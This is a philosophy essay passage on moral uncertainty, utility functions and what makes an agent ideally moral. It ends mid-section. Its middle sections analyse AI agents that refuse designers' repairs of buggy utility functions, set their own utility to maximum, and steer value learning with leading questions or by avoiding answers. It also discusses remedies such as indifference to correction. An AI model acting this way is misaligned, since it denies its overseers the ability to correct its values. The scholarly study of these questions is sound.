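Giving to the charity has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and giving to her family has one of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. She should give to the charity, even though she thinks the family-oriented theory is more likely to be true, because far more is at stake if the impartial theory is true. An agent that followed only the most likely theory would ignore this difference in stakes. People wear seat belts for the same reason, even on journeys that will almost certainly end safely.

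The method needs numbers that moral theories rarely contain. A believer in the Ten Commandments, for example, has none to put in the table. Even when a theory has a utility scale, its zero and unit are arbitrary. If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, they become 10 and 0.1, and the theory still ranks every option and gamble as it did before. But the charity now scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 and the family about 36, so under this method the lottery winner should give to her family, even though her moral opinions haven't changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides no way to compare utilities between people or between moral theories.

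A theory with enormous stakes can also determine the result of the calculation, even if the agent thinks it is almost certainly false. Suppose the lottery winner gives a credence of one in a thousand to a third theory, on which helping her family is better by a million units. This adds 1,000 units to the family's side, which is more than the charity's lead of 384, so she helps her family.

Makins traces these problems to a common source and proposes that the agent ask how much she would desire an option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers are then on one scale, because they all measure her own desires. This is a sensible account of rational choice under moral uncertainty, but it is less help in defining an ideally moral agent, because someone who didn't care about morality could put zeros throughout the table. The definition would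 have to add that the agent has the right desires, and it would again have to explain what "right" means.

On either version, the agent's conduct depends on its credences, and the formula puts no limits on those. A fanatic who is 99 per cent sure of an atrocious theory may maximise expected choiceworthiness perfectly while committing atrocities. The approach does offer practical guidance, because a person can use it, at least roughly, before anyone has settled which moral theory is true.

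### Caring about what is right

A person can want to do what is right in two ways. She may care about particular things that are in fact right or good, such as honesty or a friend's safety, which philosophers call a de re desire. Or she may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which they call a de dicto desire.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. If Huck had been determined above all to do whatever was right, he would have turned Jim in. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, defends a family of views on which Huck deserves praise because he acts out of concern for his friend's well-being, which is morally important. On these views, ideologically motivated war criminals deserve blame even if they sincerely believe that they are acting rightly.

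In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that the de dicto motive is a kind of fetish. He observed that good people's motives tend to follow their moral judgements. If an argument convinces a conscientious voter that she should support a different party, she will normally come to want to vote for it. One explanation is that she had a standing desire to do whatever is right, and has learned that this means voting for the other party. Smith rejected this explanation because it implies that good people have the wrong sort of concern, wanting their children to be well only because it is right to want it. He proposed instead that when a rational person judges something to be right, the judgement produces a direct desire for it. He compared the fetishist to the husband in Bernard Williams's example, who saves his drowning wife only after reflecting that morality permits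 it, and so has "one thought too many".

The charge is fair against someone whose only final value is to do what is right. It is much weaker against a mother who loves her children for their own sake and also wants to do right by people generally. Her desire to do right can stay in the background until her love fails or goes too far, for instance when she is tempted to use her position to get her son a job. Smith's opponents have replied along these lines, and an ideally moral agent could have both motives.

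The de dicto motive also gives an agent a reason to look for mistakes in its own values. Someone who cares only about particular things has no such reason. Huck's affection happened to be for someone who needed protecting, but a boy with the same loyalty to a gang of slave-catchers would have had no motive to question it. Firth's observer and Kant's holy will can't, by definition, discover that their values are wrong. Adam Smith's ordinary citizens can, because they begin with biased judges and want to be worthy of praise, not merely to receive it.

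An agent that is uncertain between moral theories also has reason to find out which one is true, and the lottery example shows how much an inquiry could be worth to it. On the original numbers, the lottery winner's best option is worth 424. Suppose she could find out which theory is true before choosing. With probability 0.4 she would learn that the impartial theory is true and give to the charity, which is worth 1,000. With probability 0.6 she would learn that the family-oriented theory is true and give to her family, which is worth 60. The expected value is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 60 = 436, so she should be willing to give up as much as 12 units to find out. If she had a credence of 1 in the impartial theory, she would give up nothing, because no answer she thought possible could change her choice. The same is true of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a single fixed utility function.

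The inquiry can help only if she gives some credence to the true theory, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero. She also needs to know what would count as evidence for one moral theory over another. A barometer reading is evidence about rain because falling air pressure lowers the reading and tends to bring rain, but there is no agreed account of what could connect evidence to a moral truth.

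## The buggy-utility-function objection

When a program does something its programmer didn't want, the programmer has a reason to look for a bug. An agent with a bug in its utility function has no such reason, because the function determines what the agent wants. The objection from a buggy utility function builds on this difference. It is a reconstruction that combines arguments from several writers, and it has three premises and two conclusions:

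1. An ideally rational agent judges every option by its present utility function.
2. If the agent can change its utility function, replacing the function is one of its options.
3. A replacement usually scores worse than the present function, by the measure of the present function.
4. So an agent with a flawed utility function will usually keep it and judge it correct.
5. So self-endorsement, a utility function's approval of itself, cannot show that the function is correct.

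The first premise follows from the orthodox view of rational choice, which has a rule for revising probabilities but none for revising utilities. The objection is that, even if an ideally moral agent is possible, we couldn't recognise one by its perfect rationality and its satisfaction with its own values, since an agent with terrible values could have both.

### People born on a Tuesday

Suppose an agent has ten units of aid to distribute. Each unit adds 3 to the welfare of anyone born on a Tuesday and 1 to the welfare of anyone else. The designers wanted the agent to value everyone's welfare equally, but a faulty line in its utility function gives no weight to the welfare of people born on a Tuesday.

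The designers notice and offer to repair the function. If the agent accepts, it will give all ten units to people born on a Tuesday, because they benefit most. If it refuses, it will give all ten to other people.

| Option | Score by the buggy function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the repair | 0 | 30 |

The agent uses the buggy function to decide, so it compares 10 with 0 and refuses. It may understand the situation perfectly, and know both how much good the aid would do and that a programmer made a mistake. This knowledge doesn't change its scores, because the function counts the welfare of certain people and gives no weight to what the designers wanted.

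The phrase "judge it correct" in step 4 is therefore ambiguous. A utility function ranks outcomes and contains no claim about its own correctness. If the agent takes "the correct function" to mean the one whose use leads to the best outcomes, it will call its own function correct. If it takes the phrase to mean the function its designers intended, it may truthfully say that its function is incorrect and still keep it.

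The word "usually" belongs in step 3 because a replacement scores worse only if it would lead to choices that the present function ranks lower. If nobody within reach of the aid was born on a Tuesday, both functions lead to the same distribution, so the repair also scores 10 and the agent has no reason to resist it.

### Three standards for a bug

To call a utility function buggy is to measure it against a standard, and at least three are available:

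- The designer's intention: the function differs from the one its designers meant to build.
- The agent's own reflection: the agent would reject the function if it thought about it carefully and with better information.
- Moral truth: the function ranks outcomes differently from the morally correct ranking, if there is one.

A utility function can be morally wrong even when it does what its makers intended, and a mistake in writing it can make it morally better. Suppose a charity's founder believes people born on a Tuesday are cursed and orders the programmers to leave them out. The resulting function is identical to the one in the example, but it is exactly what the founder intended. If it is morally wrong to ignore people because of the day they were born, it is just as wrong in this version. Similarly, a programmer for a slaveholding government might forget to exclude the slaves. The government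 would consider this a bug, though it brings the function closer to moral truth.

The three premises don't mention a flaw, so they hold for both good and bad utility functions and don't require a standard for telling them apart. Step 4 does require one, and either the designer's intention or moral truth would work, since a function can violate either without affecting the scores the agent uses.

The agent's own reflection fits less well. If reflection only means working out more carefully which outcomes the present function ranks highest, a consistent function will always pass and so has no bug in this sense. If reflection could lead the agent to reject the function, the agent must be responding to something else, such as an argument or a competing desire, and Premise 1 doesn't fully describe how the agent judges.

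Step 5 has to use the same standard as step 4. If that standard is the designer's intention, the conclusion is a warning to engineers not to count on the machine to report their mistakes. A conclusion about ideally moral agents requires moral truth, or another standard that could support it.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

Researchers in artificial intelligence have done the most to develop the premises, because a program may be able to rewrite its own code, while people have little direct control over what they want. The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals almost regardless of what those goals are.

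He reasons that a change of goal affects everything the agent does afterwards, and that the agent judges that future by its current goal. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a random mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist. It would then stop collecting books and work against its original goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

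Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain the crucial step with a machine that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each will lead to, so it will probably keep making paperclips.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, which he said arise because the agent's utility function physically exists somewhere in the world. An agent could have the peculiar goal of having its stored utility function equal zero for as long as possible, which it would achieve by overwriting the function. An agent with a very large utility function might save storage by deleting parts it never expects to use. A third exception, which involves conflict with other agents, is much more common in theory than either of these.

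### A theorem about self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. They measure its performance by its original utility function, u₁, which gives every step a value from 0 to 1:

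performance = E[u₁(h₁) + γ · u₁(h₂) + γ² · u₁(h₃) + …].

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the agent's history up to each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. The expectation takes into account that the agent may have changed itself along the way.

Whether the agent preserves its goal depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent.

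A hedonistic agent scores each future step using the utility function it will have at that step. One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program types the command, after which chess no longer affects its utility. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this guarantees a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible.

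An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change how it acts later. All modifications look equally good to it, so it may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent uses its present function and foresees the effects of a modification. The realistic chess program would leave the command alone, because a future self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games. By the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by u₁ in every situation the agent actually reaches.

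The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switched to a policy that would do worse according to u₁ after some observation. Its beliefs give every possible observation a probability above zero, so the switch lowers its expected total, if only slightly. Keeping the old policy would have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

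An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) used a rule that the agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains from it. Everitt and colleagues dropped this rule, so their theorem covers agents that break ties in any way. An agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the theorem's three main assumptions: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification would change its later behaviour, and the function doesn't favour modification. Many learning programs don't meet one of these assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises perfectly. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), imperfect optimisation can make an agent diverge exponentially from its original goal, while inaccurate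 knowledge has no such effect.

These limits matter a lot to engineers but less to the objection, because it concerns an ideally rational agent. An agent whose own errors lead it away from a bad utility function is not especially likely to move towards a better one.

The theorem supports the objection because it doesn't establish whether u₁ is any good. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well as measured by u₁, and they warn that if u₁ is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. A realistic agent with the Tuesday bug refuses the repair for the same reason the realistic chess program refuses to type the command.

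Building an agent that violates premise 1 would not solve the problem. A hedonistic agent violates it and would accept the Tuesday repair, because it would compare a score of 10 under the old function with 30 under the new one. But it would be even more eager to adopt a function that gave the highest possible score to leaving all the aid in a warehouse.

### Changing a utility function for gain

Rational agents sometimes have a reason to change their utility functions. Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveals this desire to an opponent. The opponent then becomes more hesitant to attack, because a threat of retaliation is more convincing from someone who would enjoy carrying it out.

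Miller and colleagues extend this idea to promises, negotiations and blackmail. Suppose two agents must split 100 dollars and get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly acquires a utility function that makes any share below 80 dollars unbearable, the other will probably settle for 20. If both do this, both get nothing. An agent can also deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in. In every case, adopting the new function has to lead to a better outcome by the old function's standard, and the other side has to be able to observe the change at least partly.

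Omohundro also describes less voluntary bargains. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one that has lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

A bargain could even improve the function with the Tuesday bug. Suppose people born on a Tuesday own a warehouse with thirty more units of aid, and will hand them over if they can trust the agent to give them half of the total. A promise isn't enough, because once the agent had all forty units, its present function would favour giving them all to other people. So the agent rewrites its function to heavily penalise breaking the promise. Other people then receive twenty units, which scores 20 by the old function, compared with 10 without the bargain. By the intended function, the result is worth 20 + 3 × 20 = 80.

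The agent has moved closer to what its designers wanted, but it hasn't discovered a mistake. It would have made the same deal with someone who wanted to burn half the aid.

A series of such changes can end very badly by the agent's original standard. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a function that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, even though it approved of each change at the time.

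The agent could have protected itself by adding a condition to the first change that ruled out any later change that was worse by its original utility function. But the condition would have made the agent a less trustworthy ally. And if the original function had a bug, the condition would have preserved it.

### An agent that doubts its utility function

So far the agent with the Tuesday bug has had no doubts about its function. Suppose instead that it has a credence p that the intended function is correct and 1 − p that the buggy one is. It can then weigh the two scores by these credences, as in the method of maximising expected choiceworthiness:

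Keep: (1 − p) × 10 + p × 10 = 10.

Repair: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 30 = 30p.

The agent accepts the repair if 30p is greater than 10, that is, if p is above one third. At p = 0.4, for example, the repair is worth 12. If p is zero, no argument or evidence will persuade the agent, since Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

The calculation assumes that both functions measure welfare in the same units, which is reasonable here because they differ only in whom they count.

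Premise 1 still applies when the agent has doubts, because the agent judges the repair by its present utility function, which is now the weighted mixture. Whether it can recover from a bug depends on what the designers included in the mixture, so a mistake there could be as hard to correct as a mistake in a single function.

An agent that is unsure about its values also needs to be willing to learn about them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that this is hard to arrange, because an agent's current values can motivate it to manipulate the process of acquiring new ones. For instance, it might ask leading questions, or question people who are likely to give answers that suit its current values.

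His example, which he borrows from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. Armstrong's agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w given e, a) × [Σ u(w) × P(u is correct in w)],

where e is its evidence so far, the first sum runs over possible worlds w, and the second over possible utility functions u. If the agent asks, there is an even chance that it will learn that cake is right and make one, and an even chance that it will learn that death is right and cause three. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, it will cause three deaths and hope for the best, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it asks.

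But a small change to the formula reverses the decision. Suppose the agent uses its present credences to score what it will do after hearing the answer. Even in the world where it has learned that cake is right, it then values the cake at only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and in the other world it values the deaths at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The expected value of asking is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent prefers not to know. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by altering the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

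With the correct formula, the agent can still avoid the truth if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its credences stay at one half until it hears the word. Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1, and not asking will lead to three deaths, worth 1.5 by its present credences, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. His remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the agent's expected future credence in any utility function:

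E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct).

An agent that is certain it would hear "cake" must therefore already be certain that cake is right. This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other but doesn't know which is easier to make, and it expects to hear that "the moral option is the hard one". Its overall credences would stay at one half each, so the condition holds. But it would expect to achieve 1 if it heard this and 1.5 if it didn't, so it would rather not hear. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as that cakes are the easy option. He admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

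An agent that does meet it can have reason to learn which function is correct even when it would refuse an immediate repair. At p = 0.2, the Tuesday agent would refuse the repair, which is worth only 6. But if it could first ask which function is correct, its expected value would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, so it should ask.

What the agent should ask, and whom, depends on what "correct" means. If it means "intended by the designers", the question is an ordinary factual one that the designers can answer. Armstrong has something like this in mind, since he doesn't assume moral realism and uses "moral fact" for any fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its values. He also points out that an agent could ignore the true morality even if there were one. If "correct" means "morally true", the designers' answer helps only as far as they know about morality.

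Armstrong also describes an agent that has no doubts but doesn't mind being corrected. When it receives a signal to replace its function u with v, it subtracts the utility it now expects from v and adds what it would have expected from u if the change had failed. In the Tuesday case, the repaired agent expects 30 from the new function, so it subtracts 30 and adds the 10 it would have expected from the old one. It gets 10 whether or not the repair goes ahead, so it neither resists nor encourages the repair.

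This stops the agent from resisting repair, but someone else still has to find the bug. The agent would be just as indifferent to a signal that made it ignore people born on a Wednesday.

### The HapMax debate

In February 2011, members of LessWrong argued about whether a utility function with horrible consequences must contain a bug. *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011) described a rule called HapMax, which tells an agent to maximise happiness minus pain, added up over all people and all moments. In its example, a hundred-foot monster appears in Tokyo and explains that eating people makes it so happy that its pleasure outweighs all the suffering and lost years of its victims. A true follower of HapMax would stand in front of the tanks to give the monster more time to eat. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster as a problem for utilitarianism.

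The post attributed this result to addition, which allows one enormous term to outweigh everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, objected that HapMax is undesirable by human preferences, not its own. jimrandomh replied that no actual monster was needed, because a bug or a cosmic ray could make the agent treat an ordinary person as one. PhilGoetz then denied that HapMax was buggy, arguing that a huge change in the input had produced a huge change in the output. Another commenter, Manfred, also saw no internal error and added that HapMax would suit its creators if they shared its values.

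The cosmic ray and the monster cause different kinds of failure. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes one man's happiness count a billion times over, the agent is no longer following HapMax, and even a devoted utilitarian would want to fix it. With a real monster, the agent is following HapMax correctly, but the result is unwelcome. The creators might then say that they never wanted this result and wrote down the wrong rule. In that case, HapMax matches their specification but has a bug relative to what they were trying to achieve.

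The designers might instead let the monster eat. One commenter observed that some moral philosophers accept conclusions of this kind. In that case HapMax would be what its designers intended, and the remaining objection would be that they are wrong about morality. PhilGoetz thought it wasn't obvious that they were. He asked whether anyone would prefer both passengers in a space capsule to die if there was only enough oxygen for one to reach Earth.

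jimrandomh also listed several ways in which part of a utility function can go wrong. It can go missing, appear when it shouldn't, take on an extreme value, contain random errors, or apply far more often than anyone expected. The Tuesday bug is a case of a missing part. The suggested protection is to specify each value several times in different ways, then combine the parts so that no single mistake can cause a disaster. The price is some vulnerability to exploitation, since only adding the parts together guarantees that nobody can lead the agent through a series of bets that is certain to lose.

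This approach could catch the Tuesday bug. Suppose one part of the function counts people by date of birth and another by address. The two counts would differ by about a seventh of the population, and the agent could have a standing preference to consult its designers about any large difference. It would find the mistake without violating premise 1, because its present function would include that preference. But comparing the parts can expose only errors that they don't share. The founder who thought that Tuesday's children were cursed would have left them out of both parts, so the counts would match.

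### Whether "bug" needs an outside standard

Yudkowsky's comment about HapMax suggests a more general reply to the objection. Perhaps "buggy" only ever means "ranked low by some other utility function". The intended function and the function with the Tuesday bug each give the other a low score. Anyone who calls one of them buggy is merely siding with the other, and without an outside standard, there is no flawed function of the kind step 4 assumes.

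The reply is right that calling a utility function "buggy" requires a standard to judge it by. Engineering has such a standard because designers usually know roughly what they wanted, but whether ethics has one is an open question.

But step 5 holds even if we can't say which function is flawed. A second agent that had the intended function would compare 30 with 10 and refuse to have the buggy one installed. Both agents endorse their own functions, but the two functions rank the same distributions of aid in opposite orders, so at most one of them matches the correct ranking, if there is one.

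Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose we think an agent's utility function has an even chance of being correct, and then learn that the agent endorses it. If the agent would certainly endorse it either way, the probability is still one half. Self-endorsement does rule out a few odd cases, such as Omohundro's agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero. But almost every utility function passes this test, so passing it is very weak evidence of correctness.

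Now suppose that no ranking is correct. Self-endorsement still can't show that a function is correct, but only because no function is. The objection then does no damage, but there is also no moral standard for an ideally moral agent to meet. Someone could restore a standard by stipulating that a function is correct if it endorses itself, but then the buggy function, the intended function and the function of almost any ideally rational agent, however cruel, would all be correct. Anyone who wants to say that the Tuesday agent itself is mistaken, and not just that its programmer was, needs either a moral truth that the agent has missed or a kind of reflection that draws on more than its present utility function.

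## Whether beliefs face the same problem as values

An ideally rational agent needs a prior as well as a utility function, and it has to judge the prior partly by using it. If a flawed prior can survive this as easily as the Tuesday bug does, the objection from a buggy utility function may also apply to rational belief. Few people think the existence of bad priors means there is no such thing as a rational belief, so it would be odd to reject the idea of a correct utility function because bad ones exist.

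### The anti-inductor

Suppose Clara and Dan watch a coin of unknown bias come up heads nine times in a row. Clara uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. After h heads and t tails, it gives

P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2),

so she expects heads with probability 10/11. Dan is an anti-inductor, which means he thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. He uses the reversed rule, with t + 1 on top instead of h + 1, and expects heads with probability 1/11.

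Dan has now been wrong eight times in a row. (Both rules gave even odds on the first flip.) This should worry him, but he applies the reversed rule to his own record as well as to the coin. After eight failures and no successes, it gives him a 9/10 chance of being right next time. By the same rule, Clara's eight successes count against her. Yudkowsky describes minds like Dan's in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). When asked why they keep using priors that never seem to work, they reply that it has never worked for them before.

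Dan's beliefs are nevertheless coherent, as two imaginary urns can illustrate. Each urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and after every draw someone puts the ball back and adds another. In the first urn, the new ball has the same mark as the one drawn, so after nine heads the urn holds ten heads and one tails. In the second, the new ball has the opposite mark, so after nine heads the urn holds one heads and ten tails. Clara's probabilities fit the first urn. Dan's are exactly those of a Bayesian who is certain that the coin behaves like the second urn and who updates correctly after every flip.

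Reasoning like Dan's is sometimes even right, because the same draws can make red likely or unlikely depending on the prior. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If the chance of red is fixed and was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/11 that the next ball is red. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour and the drawn balls stay out, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11.

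Anyone who defines an ideally rational agent must therefore choose between allowing any coherent prior and allowing only sensible ones. The first option gives a precise definition, but it admits people who seem plainly irrational, possibly including Dan. The second requires specifying which priors are sensible, and AIXI's dependence on its reference machine shows how hard that is. Defining an ideally moral agent involves the same choice, between allowing any coherent values and specifying the right ones.

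### Lewis on methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how much it matters whether a way of forming beliefs passes its own test. An inductive method is a systematic way of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. Such a method can be used to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He compared such methods to consumer magazines that rank one another. Readers can't learn from the magazines which one to trust unless they already trust one of them.

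Lewis thinks that a trustworthy method must be immodest, meaning that by its own estimate no other method is more accurate. If you trust a method and by its estimate another is more accurate, you should switch to that one. If the second method favours a third, you should switch again, so only an immodest method can keep your trust. But immodesty is not enough to make a method trustworthy. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who wants to know whether crystal gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes".

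Whether this requirement helps anyone choose depends on how many methods satisfy it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, which add some imaginary observations to the real ones. If s things have been observed and sᵢ of them were of kind i, the probability that the next is of kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where k is the number of kinds and λ is the number of imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. A larger λ makes for slower learning, and an infinite one for none at all. At λ = 0 there are no imaginary observations, so the observed frequency is the whole answer.

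Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind is, and proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. This seems to solve the problem of choosing a prior, but Lewis thought the result was clearly unreasonable when everything in the sample is of one kind. After nine heads, for example, the immodest method is λ = 0. Someone using it would be certain that the next flip will be heads, and would have been just as certain after a single flip. Lewis preferred to reject the measure of accuracy rather than the requirement of immodesty.

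With a simpler measure, everybody passes. Suppose we score a forecast by its squared distance from what happens, so that a probability q for heads has an error of (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Someone whose own probability for heads is p expects this forecast to have an error of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The result is smallest when q equals p, so Clara and Dan each expect their own forecast of the tenth flip to be the best.

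| Forecast for heads | Error Clara expects | Error Dan expects | Actual error if it lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's, 10/11 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Dan's, 1/11 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The two middle columns have the same pattern as the Tuesday case, in which each of two utility functions came out ahead when it was used to score both. So a flawed prior passes an evaluation based on itself, much as a flawed utility function does. The last column differs because its numbers depend on how the coin lands, not on what Clara or Dan expects.

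### Yudkowsky on justification without a foundation

If every belief needs a justification, and every justification needs another, it seems that people must go on forever, go round in a circle or stop at something they can't justify. Yudkowsky responds that they should keep examining their assumptions with all the intelligence they have, rather than declare any assumption off limits, even though that intelligence depends on some of those assumptions. When he examines Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, he finds that it has usually worked, that the universe looks like the kind of place where it would work, and that natural selection would have eliminated brains with the opposite preference.

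This is a loop, but Yudkowsky thinks it differs from ordinary circular reasoning. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other, but nothing connects the paper to any helium, so its claim about helium could be right only by coincidence. Brains do have a connection to the world, because an animal that looked for food only where it had never found any would have starved.

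He also considers an objection much like the one about utility functions. If we generated minds at random and let each reflect until its beliefs about its own reliability were stable, most of them would presumably be wrong. He answers that human minds came from natural selection, which isn't random.

This answer should satisfy people who already learn from experience, but it wouldn't persuade Dan, who can examine the reversed rule using all his intelligence and still approve of it. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. He remarks that you can't explain any argument to a rock, and he doubts that his own advice, "Don't be born with a stupid prior", will satisfy philosophers.

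His test, which requires a causal explanation of how a mind came to be right, is still worth applying to values. Such an explanation is fairly easy to give for expectations about food, but it is much less obvious why the process that gave people their final values would have favoured correct ones.

### The argument from parity

Some philosophers use the similarity between beliefs and values to defend morality. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo compares moral facts, such as the fact that an act is wrong, with epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is justified or irrational. His core argument has five steps:

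1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either.
2. But there are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts too.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is correct.
5. So moral realism is correct.

Cuneo defends the first step by going through the features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Moral facts are supposed to give people reasons regardless of what they want, they don't fit easily into a scientific picture of the world, they seem to explain very little, and people persistently disagree about them. He argues that epistemic facts share these features. For example, suppose someone is determined to think the worst of you and then sees you rescue children from a fire. The evidence justifies him in believing that you are brave, even though he would rather not believe it.

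The second step is hard to deny without undermining your own position. If there are no epistemic facts, there is no reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts.

The argument is aimed mainly at moral error theorists, who hold that moral judgements try to describe facts that don't exist. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) examines three of their replies. Bart Streumer accepts that there are no reasons to believe anything, and argues that nobody can believe this. Jonas Olson holds that reasons for belief depend on a person's goals, just as a student has a reason to read a logic book because she wants to pass an exam. According to the paper, even this ordinary reason includes something that doesn't depend on her desires. Her goal of passing counts in favour of reading the book, however much she would like to watch television.

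Cowie gives the third reply in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*. He compares epistemic facts to numbers, which many philosophers accept only because science can't do without them. On this view, epistemic facts get an exemption because denying them is self-defeating, but moral facts don't. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* responds with the case of Alice, who doesn't believe in ghosts or ghouls because they are spooky and nothing spooky exists. If science then establishes that there are ghosts, she can no longer dismiss ghouls just for being spooky. Likewise, someone who accepts binding reasons for belief needs a reason other than spookiness to reject binding moral reasons.

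Chris Heathwood raises what seems to be a more serious difficulty. He thinks epistemic facts may be merely descriptive, while moral facts are not, and he admits that he doesn't welcome this conclusion as a committed moral realist. James Lenman's review of Cuneo's book makes a similar point. When people call smoke a reason to believe there is a fire, they may only mean that smoke makes fire more probable, which is true because of how smoke and fire are connected in the world. Nothing can be evidence for an intention in this sense. Cuneo and Kyriacou reply in defense of the parity argument in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* (2018).

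The anti-inductor makes Heathwood's proposal look less simple. By Dan's prior, nine heads make another head less probable, so "more probable" can't just mean more probable according to the agent. It has to refer to something outside the agent, such as how often smoke accompanies fire or how often a method gives correct predictions. But such facts exist, and nearly everyone agrees that they bear on whether a method is good. A comparable proposal for morality would need a descriptive fact that plays the same role, such as the total amount of welfare, and moral theories disagree about whether that is the right one.

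Even if the parity argument succeeds, it establishes only that there are moral facts. The designers of the Tuesday agent couldn't use it to determine whether their intended function was any better than the buggy one.

### Arguments that move every possible mind

A more informal parity argument starts from persuasion. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* observes that some people find it intolerable that a disagreement might be impossible to resolve even in principle. If a possible mind could understand every moral argument and remain unpersuaded, they feel that morality must be a matter of taste.

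But no argument in mathematics or science persuades every possible mind either, and people don't generally doubt logic for that reason. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw their conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too, and still won't draw the conclusion. Adding more premises will never help, because the tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from premises.

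That answers one bad argument against moral realism, but it doesn't show that ethics is in as good a position as physics. People who worry about persuasion may be thinking only of competent minds. A mind that reasoned like the tortoise, or like Dan on every subject, would have great trouble even feeding itself. But a machine that wants only paperclips could be an excellent physicist. So good evidence in physics would plausibly persuade any competent mind eventually, but it is much less plausible that moral arguments would.

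### Scores and convergence

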